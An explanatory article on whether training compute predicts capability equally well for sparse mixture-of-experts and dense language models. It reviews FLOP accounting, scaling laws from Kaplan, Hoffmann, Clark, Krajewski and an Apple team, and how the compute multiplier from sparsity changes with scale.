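# Does training compute predict capability equally well for sparse and dense language models?

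## Counting training compute, and what it means for it to predict capability

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers use it to forecast how good a model will be before training it.

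The habit of predicting capability from training compute formed around dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it can be many times larger than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ant Group, describes MoE as a leading way to build large language models. A dense and a sparse model can now have identical training compute but very different sizes, and it is far from obvious that they should be equally capable.

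### Experts and a router

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token is represented by a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer has two parts that update this list. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix that lengthens it, usually fourfold, applies a simple non-linear function to every number, and multiplies the result by another matrix that returns it to its original length.

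*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early and widely used OpenAI study, counted the weights in each layer. For vectors of length d, attention has 4d² weights and the feed-forward part has 8d². When d is 4,096, these are about 67 million and 134 million, so the feed-forward part has two thirds of the layer's weights.

An MoE layer keeps attention unchanged but replaces the feed-forward network with a router and many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) describes this as keeping several versions of the feed-forward weights and running only a few of them on any given token. The router is typically one small matrix. Multiplying the token's list of numbers by this matrix gives a score for each expert. The highest-scoring experts process the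 token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Suppose 16 experts, each half as wide as the original feed-forward layer, replace it in the layer above, and two run per token. Those two have 134 million parameters together, the same as the original feed-forward layer, so the arithmetic per token is unchanged apart from the router's weights, of which there are about 66,000. But the full layer now has 1,141 million parameters, up from 201 million.

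A model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are the weights used to process one token. The activation ratio is the number of experts used divided by the total number of experts, which here is 2/16, or 12.5%. The active share of all the layer's weights is higher, about 18%, because every token also uses the attention weights. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) accounts for this by dividing only the feed-forward parameters by the sparsity factor. Tian and colleagues' Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters and about 0.85 billion active ones.

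### Six operations per parameter per token

Take a single weight in a single matrix. In the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, that weight multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum. That is two operations. The backward pass works out how to change the weights so as to reduce the error, and at every matrix it needs both the effect of each weight on the error and the effect of each input, which it hands down to the layer below. Each of these again takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes four. A training run therefore costs about

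C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the estimate that Kaplan and colleagues used, and it remains the standard one.

For an MoE model, N has to mean active parameters. If the router doesn't send a token to an expert, that expert takes no part in the token's forward or backward pass, so it adds no compute. It still learns from the tokens it does receive. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of published models, also counts active parameters and adds a correction for routing.

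A hypothetical dense model with 10 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens. An MoE model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters takes about the same compute to train on the same tokens. Using its total parameters in the formula instead of its active ones gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times too much.

The 6ND rule is rough, but it is more accurate than it looks for ordinary dense models. In the DeepMind study *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations module by module for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

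Estimating training compute from parameter counts can miss substantial costs in some conditions. Attention compares each token with others in the context, and that work depends on the length of the text rather than on any parameter. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds a fraction n/12d to the cost, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width. At d = 4,096, this is 4% for a context of 2,048 tokens and roughly 270% for one of 131,072. The estimate can also miss the cost of the router, which rises with the total number of experts, including idle ones, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) explains. This cost is normally small. For a layer of 256 experts, each 2,048 wide and eight of them active, the formula in *MoRE* (2026) puts the router at about 1% of the experts' cost, but with 4,096 experts of the same kind it would be about a fifth.

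FLOP counts also differ in whether they include recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass, which adds an extra forward pass. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) includes this extra work, so its formula for dense models comes to eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Two published FLOP figures are comparable only if both follow the same convention, because including recomputation raises the count by a third.

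Attention and recomputation add to the training compute of both dense and sparse models, so they affect the ratio between the two less than they affect either total. How long training takes on real hardware is a separate question, and it is contested for sparse models.

### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

The usual measure of a model in training is its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is not fully predictable.

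A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that when model size is chosen well, the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The pattern is not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

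Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 dense models and fitted a fuller law, with model size and data as separate terms:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, at 1.69, is the floor that no model can get under. The term with A (406.4) is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with B (410.7) is the penalty for finite data. A fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Putting the invented budget of 6 × 10²² FLOP into the formula gives these predicted losses:

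| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 | 2.14 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 2.03 |
| 22 billion | 450 billion | 20 | 2.04 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 2.11 |

Compute-optimal training splits the compute budget between model size and tokens to give the lowest loss. Loss changes little near the optimum, so its exact location is hard to determine. The rounded constants above put it near 12 billion parameters for this budget, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two fitting methods give a value closer to the 22-billion row, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio has become the rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rederives it and shows that it hardly changes with scale because the compute budget drops out of the optimal ratio when the two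 exponents are nearly equal, leaving only A, B and the shared exponent.

Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both equally, by a little over three times each. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and part to its small models. To test their own advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

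So even among dense models, compute alone does not determine capability. Compute predicts loss only if the developer divided the budget sensibly between model size and training tokens, and developers often depart from the optimal split on purpose. Tian and colleagues trained the models in their architecture comparisons on more than three times the optimal number of tokens, to imitate common practice.

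The best balance between arithmetic per token and number of training tokens also differs between the architectures. Tian and colleagues estimated it for dense models and for an MoE design that runs four of 64 experts, plus one that is always on. By their formulas, at 10²⁰ FLOP the best MoE model does about a third less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trains on about 50% more tokens. If both models have the same active size and train on the same number of tokens, their compute is equal, but at least one of them is not at its optimum.

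### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing architectures because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in training compute. The compute multiplier, which avoids this problem, is the training compute a dense model needs to match a sparse model, divided by the compute the sparse model used. Tian and colleagues call it efficiency leverage and define it at equal loss, so a value of 2 means that the sparse model reached the same loss as the dense model with half the compute.

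On a chart of loss against compute, with one curve for each architecture, the multiplier is the compute at which the dense curve reaches a given loss, divided by the compute at which the MoE curve reaches the same loss. Suppose the invented MoE model ends its 6 × 10²² FLOP at a loss of 2.00. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal dense model with the same budget would end at about 2.03. That is only 1.5% higher, but the dense curve doesn't reach 2.00 until about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the multiplier is 1.8.

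The same flatness makes the multiplier sensitive to small errors. At that point on the curve, an error of 0.01 in the measured loss changes the multiplier by about a fifth. A poorly tuned baseline distorts it by a comparable amount, since anything that leaves the dense model slightly worse than it could be will look like an advantage of sparsity.

### What "predicts equally well" can mean

In the strictest sense, training compute predicts capability equally well for sparse and dense models if both lie on one curve, so that someone who knows the FLOP can state the loss without knowing the architecture. The multiplier would then be 1 everywhere. Clark and colleagues' results rule this out for raw compute, at least in the range they tested, because routing lowered the loss at every model size they tried when compute per token and training tokens were held equal. Changing the quantity on the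 horizontal axis can restore a single curve. Clark and colleagues use an "effective parameter count", which converts each sparse model into the dense size that would perform the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) instead defines the compute in a scaling law by reference to a dense model, so that sparsity becomes a more efficient way of supplying the same "logical" compute. This approach is coherent, but it puts both architectures on one curve by definition. A regulator or forecaster who has a count of operations still needs to know the conversion rate.

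In a weaker sense, compute predicts capability equally well for both architectures if their curves are parallel, a constant multiplier apart, so that a fixed correction accounts for the difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat MoE this way when accounting for algorithmic progress and set the correction at 2. They trained no MoE models themselves and took the number from a survey of earlier comparisons, so they are assuming that the correction is constant. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers some theoretical support by deriving conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents.

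The phrase can also refer to scatter, meaning how far individual models fall from the curve for their own architecture. Two architectures could have different curves and still be equally predictable, if knowing the FLOP left the same uncertainty in each. There is reason to doubt that it does. For a dense model of ordinary shape, a FLOP figure mainly leaves open the split between size and data. For an MoE model, it also leaves open the activation ratio and the granularity, meaning how finely the designer divides the experts. Tian and colleagues kept the arithmetic per token fixed, varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, and found that loss fell steadily as the model became sparser. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) concludes that dense scaling laws do not carry over to MoE models unchanged, because active and total parameters can move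 independently. A FLOP figure alone should therefore predict a sparse model's capability less precisely than a dense model's, unless developers all settle on similar designs.

### When the slopes differ

Everything about a fixed correction depends on the curves being parallel. Write the dense model's loss above the floor as a·C^−p and the MoE model's as b·C^−q. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of computes gives

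multiplier = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the compute of the MoE model. If p and q are the same, C drops out and the multiplier is a constant. If they are not, there is no single multiplier, only a function of compute. It grows without limit when q is larger, and when q is smaller it shrinks until at some scale the dense model is the cheaper one. Gundlach and colleagues make this distinction formal: a compute-equivalent gain is a function, and any one number is its value at a chosen budget.

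Their own experiment shows the effect with transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29 times at 2.5 above it, so no single number describes the advantage at every loss.

A much smaller difference in slope can still matter. Suppose an MoE design has a multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP. If its exponent is 5% larger than the dense one, the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 3.6. If it is 5% smaller, the multiplier there is about 1.1, and sparsity saves little compute. Errors of 5% in slope are easy to make with small models. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their curves, so lines fitted to their smallest runs gave different projections from lines fitted to their largest. Gundlach and colleagues, whose models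 had at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated a total gain of 3,360 times from a decade of better algorithms. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, with the curve anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to almost 36,000 times.

Published fits for MoE models differ even on whether the benefit of sparsity grows or shrinks with scale. Clark and colleagues found that the benefit of adding experts declines as the underlying model gets larger, while Tian and colleagues found a multiplier that rises with the compute budget.

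## The view that the advantage of sparsity shrinks as models grow

In 2021 and 2022, a group at Meta and another at DeepMind trained sparse and dense models at a range of sizes and found that the compute multiplier fell as the models grew. Tian and colleagues summarize the DeepMind result as an efficiency advantage that lasts only up to a certain scale. If that is right, the curves of loss against compute for sparse and dense models converge as compute rises. A FLOP count would then badly understate the capability of a small sparse model but be nearly accurate for a very large one.

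Neither study includes a training run above about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and later work from 2024 that also varied the amount of training data reached a different conclusion, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* recounts. Their case is still serious, because the decline in sparsity's advantage appears in direct measurements and with more than one kind of router.

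### From 4 times to 2 in Meta's models

Meta's researchers first posted *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* in December 2021. It compares dense models of up to 13 billion parameters with MoE models of up to 1.1 trillion. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens. In the MoE models, every second feed-forward layer has 512 experts, and the router sends each token to two of them.

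Each of these experts is as large as the feed-forward layer it replaces, and each token passes through two of them, so the MoE models do more arithmetic per token than dense models of the same width and depth. The feed-forward part holds two thirds of a layer's weights, and running it twice in half of the layers adds about a third to the arithmetic. Including recomputation, the 1.1-trillion-parameter model took 22.3 ZFLOP to train (one ZFLOP is 10²¹ operations), compared with 17.1 for the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model it most resembles.

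A sparse model almost never ends up with exactly the performance of a dense one, so the multiplier has to come from interpolation. For a chosen level of performance t, the Meta researchers took the nearest dense model below that level and the nearest one above it. They assumed that between these two, performance changes in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

log c(t) = log c_low + r × (log c_high − log c_low), where r = (t − t_low) / (t_high − t_low)

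Here c is training compute. They did the same for the MoE models and divided the dense compute by the MoE compute. For example, the dense models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters took 17.1 and 32.7 ZFLOP to train, and averaged 72.2 and 74.2 on a set of zero-shot tasks, which give the model no worked examples. A score of 73.2 is halfway between them, so the formula estimates that a dense model would need 23.6 ZFLOP to reach it, the geometric mean of the two compute figures. This method is attractive because it needs no scaling law and does not extrapolate beyond the models that were actually trained.

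In language modelling overall, the MoE models needed about a quarter of the compute to match dense models trained with 2 to 6 ZFLOP, but only about half to match dense models trained with around 30 ZFLOP. The advantage varied a good deal with the kind of text and did not carry over to fine-tuning.

The zero-shot scores fit the lower of the two numbers. The largest MoE model averaged 75.0, beating the 13-billion-parameter dense model, which took 47% more compute to train. No dense model scored higher than 75.0, so the compute a dense model would need to match the MoE model has to be extrapolated. On a line extended through the two largest dense models, a score of 75.0 takes about 42 ZFLOP, which gives a multiplier of 1.9. If the MoE score were off by up to half a point, the multiplier could be anywhere between 1.6 and 2.2.

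A fall from 4 to 2 over this range is steep. If we take 3.5 ZFLOP as the middle of the lower range, the MoE models that matched the dense ones used about 0.9 ZFLOP at the lower end and 15 ZFLOP at the upper end, so the multiplier halved while MoE compute rose seventeenfold. If both curves are power laws, the exponent for the MoE models is about 24% smaller than for the dense ones, and another seventeenfold increase in MoE compute would bring the multiplier down to 1. That would happen at about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

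That endpoint depends heavily on two rounded numbers. If the true multipliers were 3.5 and 2.4, the crossing would be at about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seventeen times as much compute. The Meta researchers also tried only one MoE configuration and did not tune it, so it is unclear from their data whether the decline comes from sparsity in general or from this particular design.

### A scaling law with experts in it

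Clark and colleagues, presenting at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2022, went further by fitting a formula. They took six dense transformers with between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters and replaced every second feed-forward layer with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts. With three routing methods, this gave 162 sparse models, or 168 models including the six dense baselines. Each token went to a single expert the same size as the original layer, so apart from the router, a sparse model used the same compute per token as the dense model it came from. The largest had about 200 billion parameters in total. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of size, a choice that later studies criticised.

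The three routing methods differ in how, or whether, the router learns. Picking an expert is an all-or-nothing choice, which ordinary training cannot improve in small steps. S-BASE multiplies the chosen expert's output by the router's score for that expert, which gives training a continuous value to adjust. It also reassigns tokens so that the experts get roughly equal shares. RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The HASH router does not learn. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one. The benefit of routing declined with model size under all three methods, so one badly designed router is unlikely to explain the decline.

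Clark and colleagues built their law in steps. In what follows, N is the number of active parameters, E is the number of experts, and logarithms are to base 10. For dense models they used the form that Kaplan and colleagues had established:

log L = a log N + d

They found a = −0.078, close to the earlier study's −0.076. At that value, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5.3%. The obvious way to bring in experts is to give them a power law of their own:

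log L = a log N + b log E + d

Under this formula, doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by the same percentage in small and large models. Because the loss of dense models also follows a power law in parameter count, that reduction matches the effect of multiplying a dense model's parameters by a fixed factor. If the formula were right, a constant correction for sparsity would work at every model size.

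It isn't right. When Clark and colleagues fitted b separately at each model size, they got these values:

| Active parameters | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | −0.035 | −0.033 | −0.031 |
| 25 million | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.029 |
| 130 million | −0.029 | −0.027 | −0.025 |
| 370 million | −0.024 | −0.022 | −0.021 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.015 |

A value of zero would mean that extra experts have no effect, and every column moves steadily towards it. With S-BASE, going from one expert to 64 lowers the loss by 13.5% at 15 million parameters but by only 7.6% at 1.3 billion. A dense model would have to be about 6.5 times larger to match the first reduction and 2.8 times larger to match the second, so the multiplier more than halves within the range that Clark and colleagues measured. Random variation is too small to explain this. Models that differed only in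 their random seed ended up within 0.01 of each other in loss, whereas 64 experts lower the loss by nearly 0.2 even at 1.3 billion parameters.

### What a positive c means

The slopes in the table change roughly in a straight line with log N. Clark and colleagues therefore added a term in which the two quantities interact:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

The slope for experts is now b + c log N. In all three fits b is negative and c is positive, so each increase in N brings the slope closer to zero. Multiplying the number of experts by the same factor therefore gives a smaller percentage improvement in a larger model.

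The term also reduces the gain from making a model larger as the number of experts grows, because the slope for model size is a + c log E. Among the S-BASE models, the exponent on size falls from 0.077 with four experts to 0.060 with 512. The sparse curve starts lower than the dense one but is flatter.

Adding the interaction term cut the error on models left out of the fit from 0.0080 to 0.0060 for S-BASE, and from 0.0090 to 0.0057 for RL-R. Without it, the formula missed some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting too low a loss for large models with many experts.

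The last step deals with very small and very large numbers of experts, where the measured losses bend away from a straight line. Clark and colleagues replaced E with an adjusted number Ê:

1/Ê = 1 / (E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

With one expert, Ê equals E_start. As the number of experts grows without limit, Ê approaches E_max, which is about 314 for S-BASE. Any number of experts therefore helps no more than 314 would if the power law held exactly. This ceiling barely improves the fit, reducing the S-BASE error from 0.0060 to 0.0058, but it matters for extrapolation. Without it, a developer could in principle reach any level of performance by adding experts to a small model.

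The joint law's six coefficients do not capture all the variation in the data. When Clark and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the error for HASH was 0.0019, a third of the joint law's error.

### The dense equivalent of a sparse model

The law yields a formula for the effective parameter count, N̄. Setting the loss of a dense model with N̄ parameters equal to that of a sparse model with N active parameters, and solving for N̄, gives

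log N̄ = [(a + c log Ê) log N + b log(Ê/E_start)] / (a + c log E_start)

For S-BASE, the published coefficients are a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009 and E_start = 1.847. With 64 experts, Ê is 53.8 and the formula reduces to log N̄ = 0.8345 log N + 1.986. The table applies this formula to five model sizes. Its last column gives the ratio the law implies for an unlimited number of experts.

| Active parameters | Dense equivalent, 64 experts | Ratio, 64 experts | Ratio, unlimited experts |
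|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 94 million | 6.3 | 16 |
| 130 million | 570 million | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 16 billion | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 37 billion | 64 billion | 1.7 | 2.3 |

These ratios are also compute multipliers. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a dense equivalent that is three times larger takes three times as much compute to train. With 64 experts, each tenfold increase in active parameters cuts the multiplier by just under a third. All the figures are approximate because the coefficients are rounded to three decimals. The last two rows are extrapolated from a sweep that stopped at 1.3 billion parameters.

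The same coefficients predict a rate of decline close to the one Meta measured. Judging by the compute used by the largest MoE model, the Meta models at the two ends of the comparison correspond to dense designs of about 250 million and 4.5 billion parameters. For 512 experts at those sizes, the law gives multipliers of 6.7 and 3.4, while Meta measured about 4 and 2. Meta's multipliers are lower partly because its models send each token to two experts, which raised their compute by about 30%. Clark and colleagues also varied the number of experts per token and found that one was always among the best options for a given amount of compute. But in both studies the multiplier halves over this range. The two teams used different data, routers and token counts, so their agreement on the rate is probably the best argument for this view.

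When Clark and colleagues plotted loss against N̄, dense and sparse models followed one power law. The advantage of sparsity can therefore shrink as models grow while a single curve still fits both kinds, as long as the conversion from N to N̄ changes with size. The conversion also changes with the text used for testing. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matches a dense model with 370 million parameters on the validation text, 284 million on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage), and 535 million on the Pile (a large public collection of text).

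Clark and colleagues also rewrote the law in terms of the arithmetic per token and the total number of parameters. In this form, nearly the same fit covered models that used one, two or four experts per token and models with experts in half or all of their layers, with a slight deviation when only a quarter of the layers had them. For their models, these two numbers together were enough to predict the loss without further details of the routing, but the arithmetic per token alone was not.

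### The size at which routing stops helping

If the multiplier keeps falling, it reaches 1 at some size. There N̄ equals N, and putting this into the formula for N̄ makes the terms in Ê cancel, which leaves

log N = −b/c, or N = 10^(−b/c)

This is the size at which the slope for experts, b + c log N, reaches zero. The slope doesn't depend on the number of experts, so models with 8, 64 and 512 experts all lose their advantage at the same size. Above that size, the best number of experts is one. The law also implies that no sparse model below that size can match a dense model above it, however many experts the sparse model has.

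Clark and colleagues put the cutoff at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. The smallest cutoff is more than 60 times the size of the largest model in their sweep. The cutoff also depends exponentially on the ratio of b to c, so small errors in either coefficient change it enormously. The published coefficients, rounded to three decimals, give about 1 trillion for S-BASE, 32 billion for RL-R and 215 billion for HASH, so rounding alone reverses the order of the last two. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also say that the cutoffs apply only to training on 130 billion tokens and should rise with more tokens.

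They did run one check at a larger size, comparing an RL-R model with 64 experts and about 7 billion active parameters to a dense model of the same size after 100 billion training tokens. If the RL-R cutoff were 9 billion, as an error of 0.01 in b would imply, the sparse model should have had almost no advantage left, but it was still well ahead. The batch size and some other settings differed from those in the main sweep, so the result cannot confirm the law's exact predictions, but it makes a cutoff as low as 9 billion unlikely.

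Clark and colleagues still recommended routing for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the range they had tested, with 64 or 128 experts, because adding more brings diminishing returns. In their conference talk, they described the decline as very slow and said that the cutoff came from details of the training setup, not from a fundamental limit of routing. Of their three methods, S-BASE has the smallest c and by far the highest cutoff, so better routing can postpone the decline. Their goal for future work was a method with c close to zero, which would keep its percentage improvement at any model size.

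## The view that the advantage grows with sparsity and with compute

Both early studies trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas a developer who scales up would normally increase the training data along with the model size. Since 2024, three research groups have repeated the comparison with token counts that vary along with model size. Two conclude that the compute multiplier from sparsity rises with the compute budget, and the third group's fitted law implies the same. If they are right, the more compute is used to train a sparse model, the more its FLOP count understates its capability.

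The three groups agree much more on the direction of the effect than on its size. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their multipliers range from about 3 to 20, and differences in the models' sparsity explain only part of that spread.

### Smaller experts and a variable amount of data

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed the earlier decline to two assumptions, both of which they relaxed in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. The assumptions were that training length is fixed and that each expert is as wide as the feed-forward layer it replaces.

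They measure expert size by granularity, G, which is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At G = 1, each expert is a full feed-forward layer. At G = 2, each is half as wide, there are twice as many of them, and the router sends each token to two instead of one. Total and active parameters stay the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from. With 64 full-sized experts it has 64 options for each token, and with 128 half-sized ones it has 8,128 possible pairs.

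The group trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens and at granularities from 1 to 16. They kept the experts' combined size at 64 times that of an ordinary feed-forward layer. They then fitted one law to the sparse models and one to a set of dense models:

Sparse: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

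N is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula adds granularity to the size term of Hoffmann and colleagues' law but not to the data term, because going from 16 to 65 billion tokens lowered the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity. Without the constant 18.1, the formula would imply that a small model could fully make up for its size by having infinitely many tiny experts. For a model with 1 billion active and 43 billion total parameters, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the predicted loss by 0.10.

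Finer experts also make the router use more compute. Krajewski and colleagues included that compute and searched for the best combination of size, data and granularity at each budget. At 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best sparse model has 1 billion active parameters, a granularity of 16 and 29 billion training tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.49. Their scaling law for dense models predicts a loss of 2.90 for the best dense model at that budget. A dense model would need roughly 20 times the compute to reach 2.49, which agrees with the multiplier of 20 that they state for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP.

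That number is already an extrapolation. A model with 3.7 billion total parameters in this design has about 86 million active ones, so training it on even 130 billion tokens takes only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, excluding routing. The dense model in the comparison used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times more than the largest sparse run could have used. The law did pass one check, in which the group removed the 20% of models with the lowest loss and refitted it. The formula hardly changed, and it predicted the missing models' losses with a typical error of 0.019. But the multiplier depends on both curves, and an error of 0.02 in loss corresponds to a noticeable amount of compute on either.

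Their explanation of why DeepMind saw a decline is less well supported than the fit. They argue that sparse models need longer training to become competitive, so when models grow but the token count stays fixed, both kinds are badly undertrained and the dense one performs better. Their fitted constants do not predict this. The sparse data term drops below the dense one after only one or two thousand tokens, and at DeepMind's 130 billion tokens, an infinitely large dense model would reach a loss of 1.51 and an infinitely large sparse one 1.19. Undertraining may still be the right explanation, but only through some effect that the fitted formula leaves out.

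### How sparse to go at a fixed budget

A team at Apple made sparsity the main variable in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, whereas Krajewski and colleagues did not vary it in their main experiments. The Apple team trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 0 to 98% of experts idle, and tuned the learning rate and several other settings. For each budget, they fitted a surface that gives the loss as a function of total model size and sparsity.

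At a given compute budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the trade-off between size and data applies to sparse models too. But loss keeps falling as sparsity increases and more experts are inactive. As sparsity rises, the best model for the budget has more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it uses less arithmetic per token and trains on more tokens.

Tian and colleagues found the same slope when they enlarged the pool of experts, at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The sparsest model, with 0.8% of its experts active, always had the lowest loss.

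All of this assumes that idle parameters can be ignored, as they are in a FLOP count. The Apple team also considered a limit on total size, as there is on real hardware, and found that the best sparsity was then no longer the highest available. A small, very sparse model does too little arithmetic per token to use its compute budget well. For models of up to about 500 million total parameters, the best one was fully dense at most of the budgets they tried. The best sparsity rises with total size and approaches 100% for large models, though at a given size a bigger budget generally lowers it.

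*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a version of the experiment that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, ran before building a model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active and varied the total number of experts. Performance improved as the total grew, and Guo (2025) reproduces the chart. The finished model has 384 experts. According to an online summary of *Kimi K2*, activating eight of 384 experts takes 1.69 times less compute than activating one in eight to reach the same performance.

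That comparison is between two sparse models, so it doesn't measure how much compute either one saves over a dense model. It does show how quickly the returns diminish, since making the model six times sparser saved about 40% of the compute. Tian and colleagues cite a similar result from 2022, in which Zoph and colleagues found that the gains shrink markedly beyond 256 experts.

### Whether the multiplier rises with compute

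The Apple team reports no significant change across compute budgets in the slope of loss against sparsity. A constant gap in loss corresponds to a growing gap in compute, because the dense curve flattens as the budget rises and each further drop of 0.1 in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

The law they fitted to their models shows the effect. With S as the share of idle experts, it is

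L = 0.94 + 16,612.5/N^0.596 + 5,455.7/D^0.395 + 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.3/((1 − S)^0.160 × N^0.160)

The last term is close to a penalty for having few active parameters, since (1 − S) × N is roughly their number. The term before it shrinks as S rises, which is an additional gain for sparse models. The Apple team does not convert the law into compute multipliers, but its constants allow this if attention makes up a quarter of a dense layer's weights, as it does in the team's models. For a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the law gives a multiplier of 3.2 with one expert in eight active and 6.3 with one in 32. Readers have estimated very similar multipliers, about 3 and 6 to 7, from the team's loss curves. At 10²¹ FLOP the law gives 4.0 and 9.4, but these figures depend on comparisons with dense models larger than any in the study.

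Extrapolating this law much further would be unwise. Its benefit from sparsity depends only on S, so it does not shrink with scale, and the lowest achievable loss is 1.40 for dense models and 1.27 for models with one expert in eight active. Below 1.40 the multiplier would be infinite, because no dense model could reach that loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this floor reflects how unpredictable text is and cannot depend on the architecture, and they used 0.47 for both architectures. The Apple law also predicts poorly for very sparse models. It accounts for 99% of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it but only 68% among the models with 98% of experts idle, which were held out as a test.

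Krajewski and colleagues get their growth from a much smaller difference in exponents. When model size and data are both optimal, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute. The exponent, derived from the two in each law, is 0.0645 for the sparse models and 0.0633 for the dense ones. This 2% gap raises the multiplier by about 5% for every tenfold increase in compute. Finer experts, which help more in larger models, and a router that takes up a smaller share of the arithmetic add a little more. Krajewski and colleagues state that the multiplier passes 40 at budgets above 10²⁵ FLOP, but their printed constants give about 34 at 5 × 10²⁵.

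Small models easily produce a 2% error in slope, so this law is weak evidence that the multiplier grows. It is better evidence that the multiplier does not fall quickly, since the decline Meta measured implies a sparse slope about a quarter smaller than the dense one.

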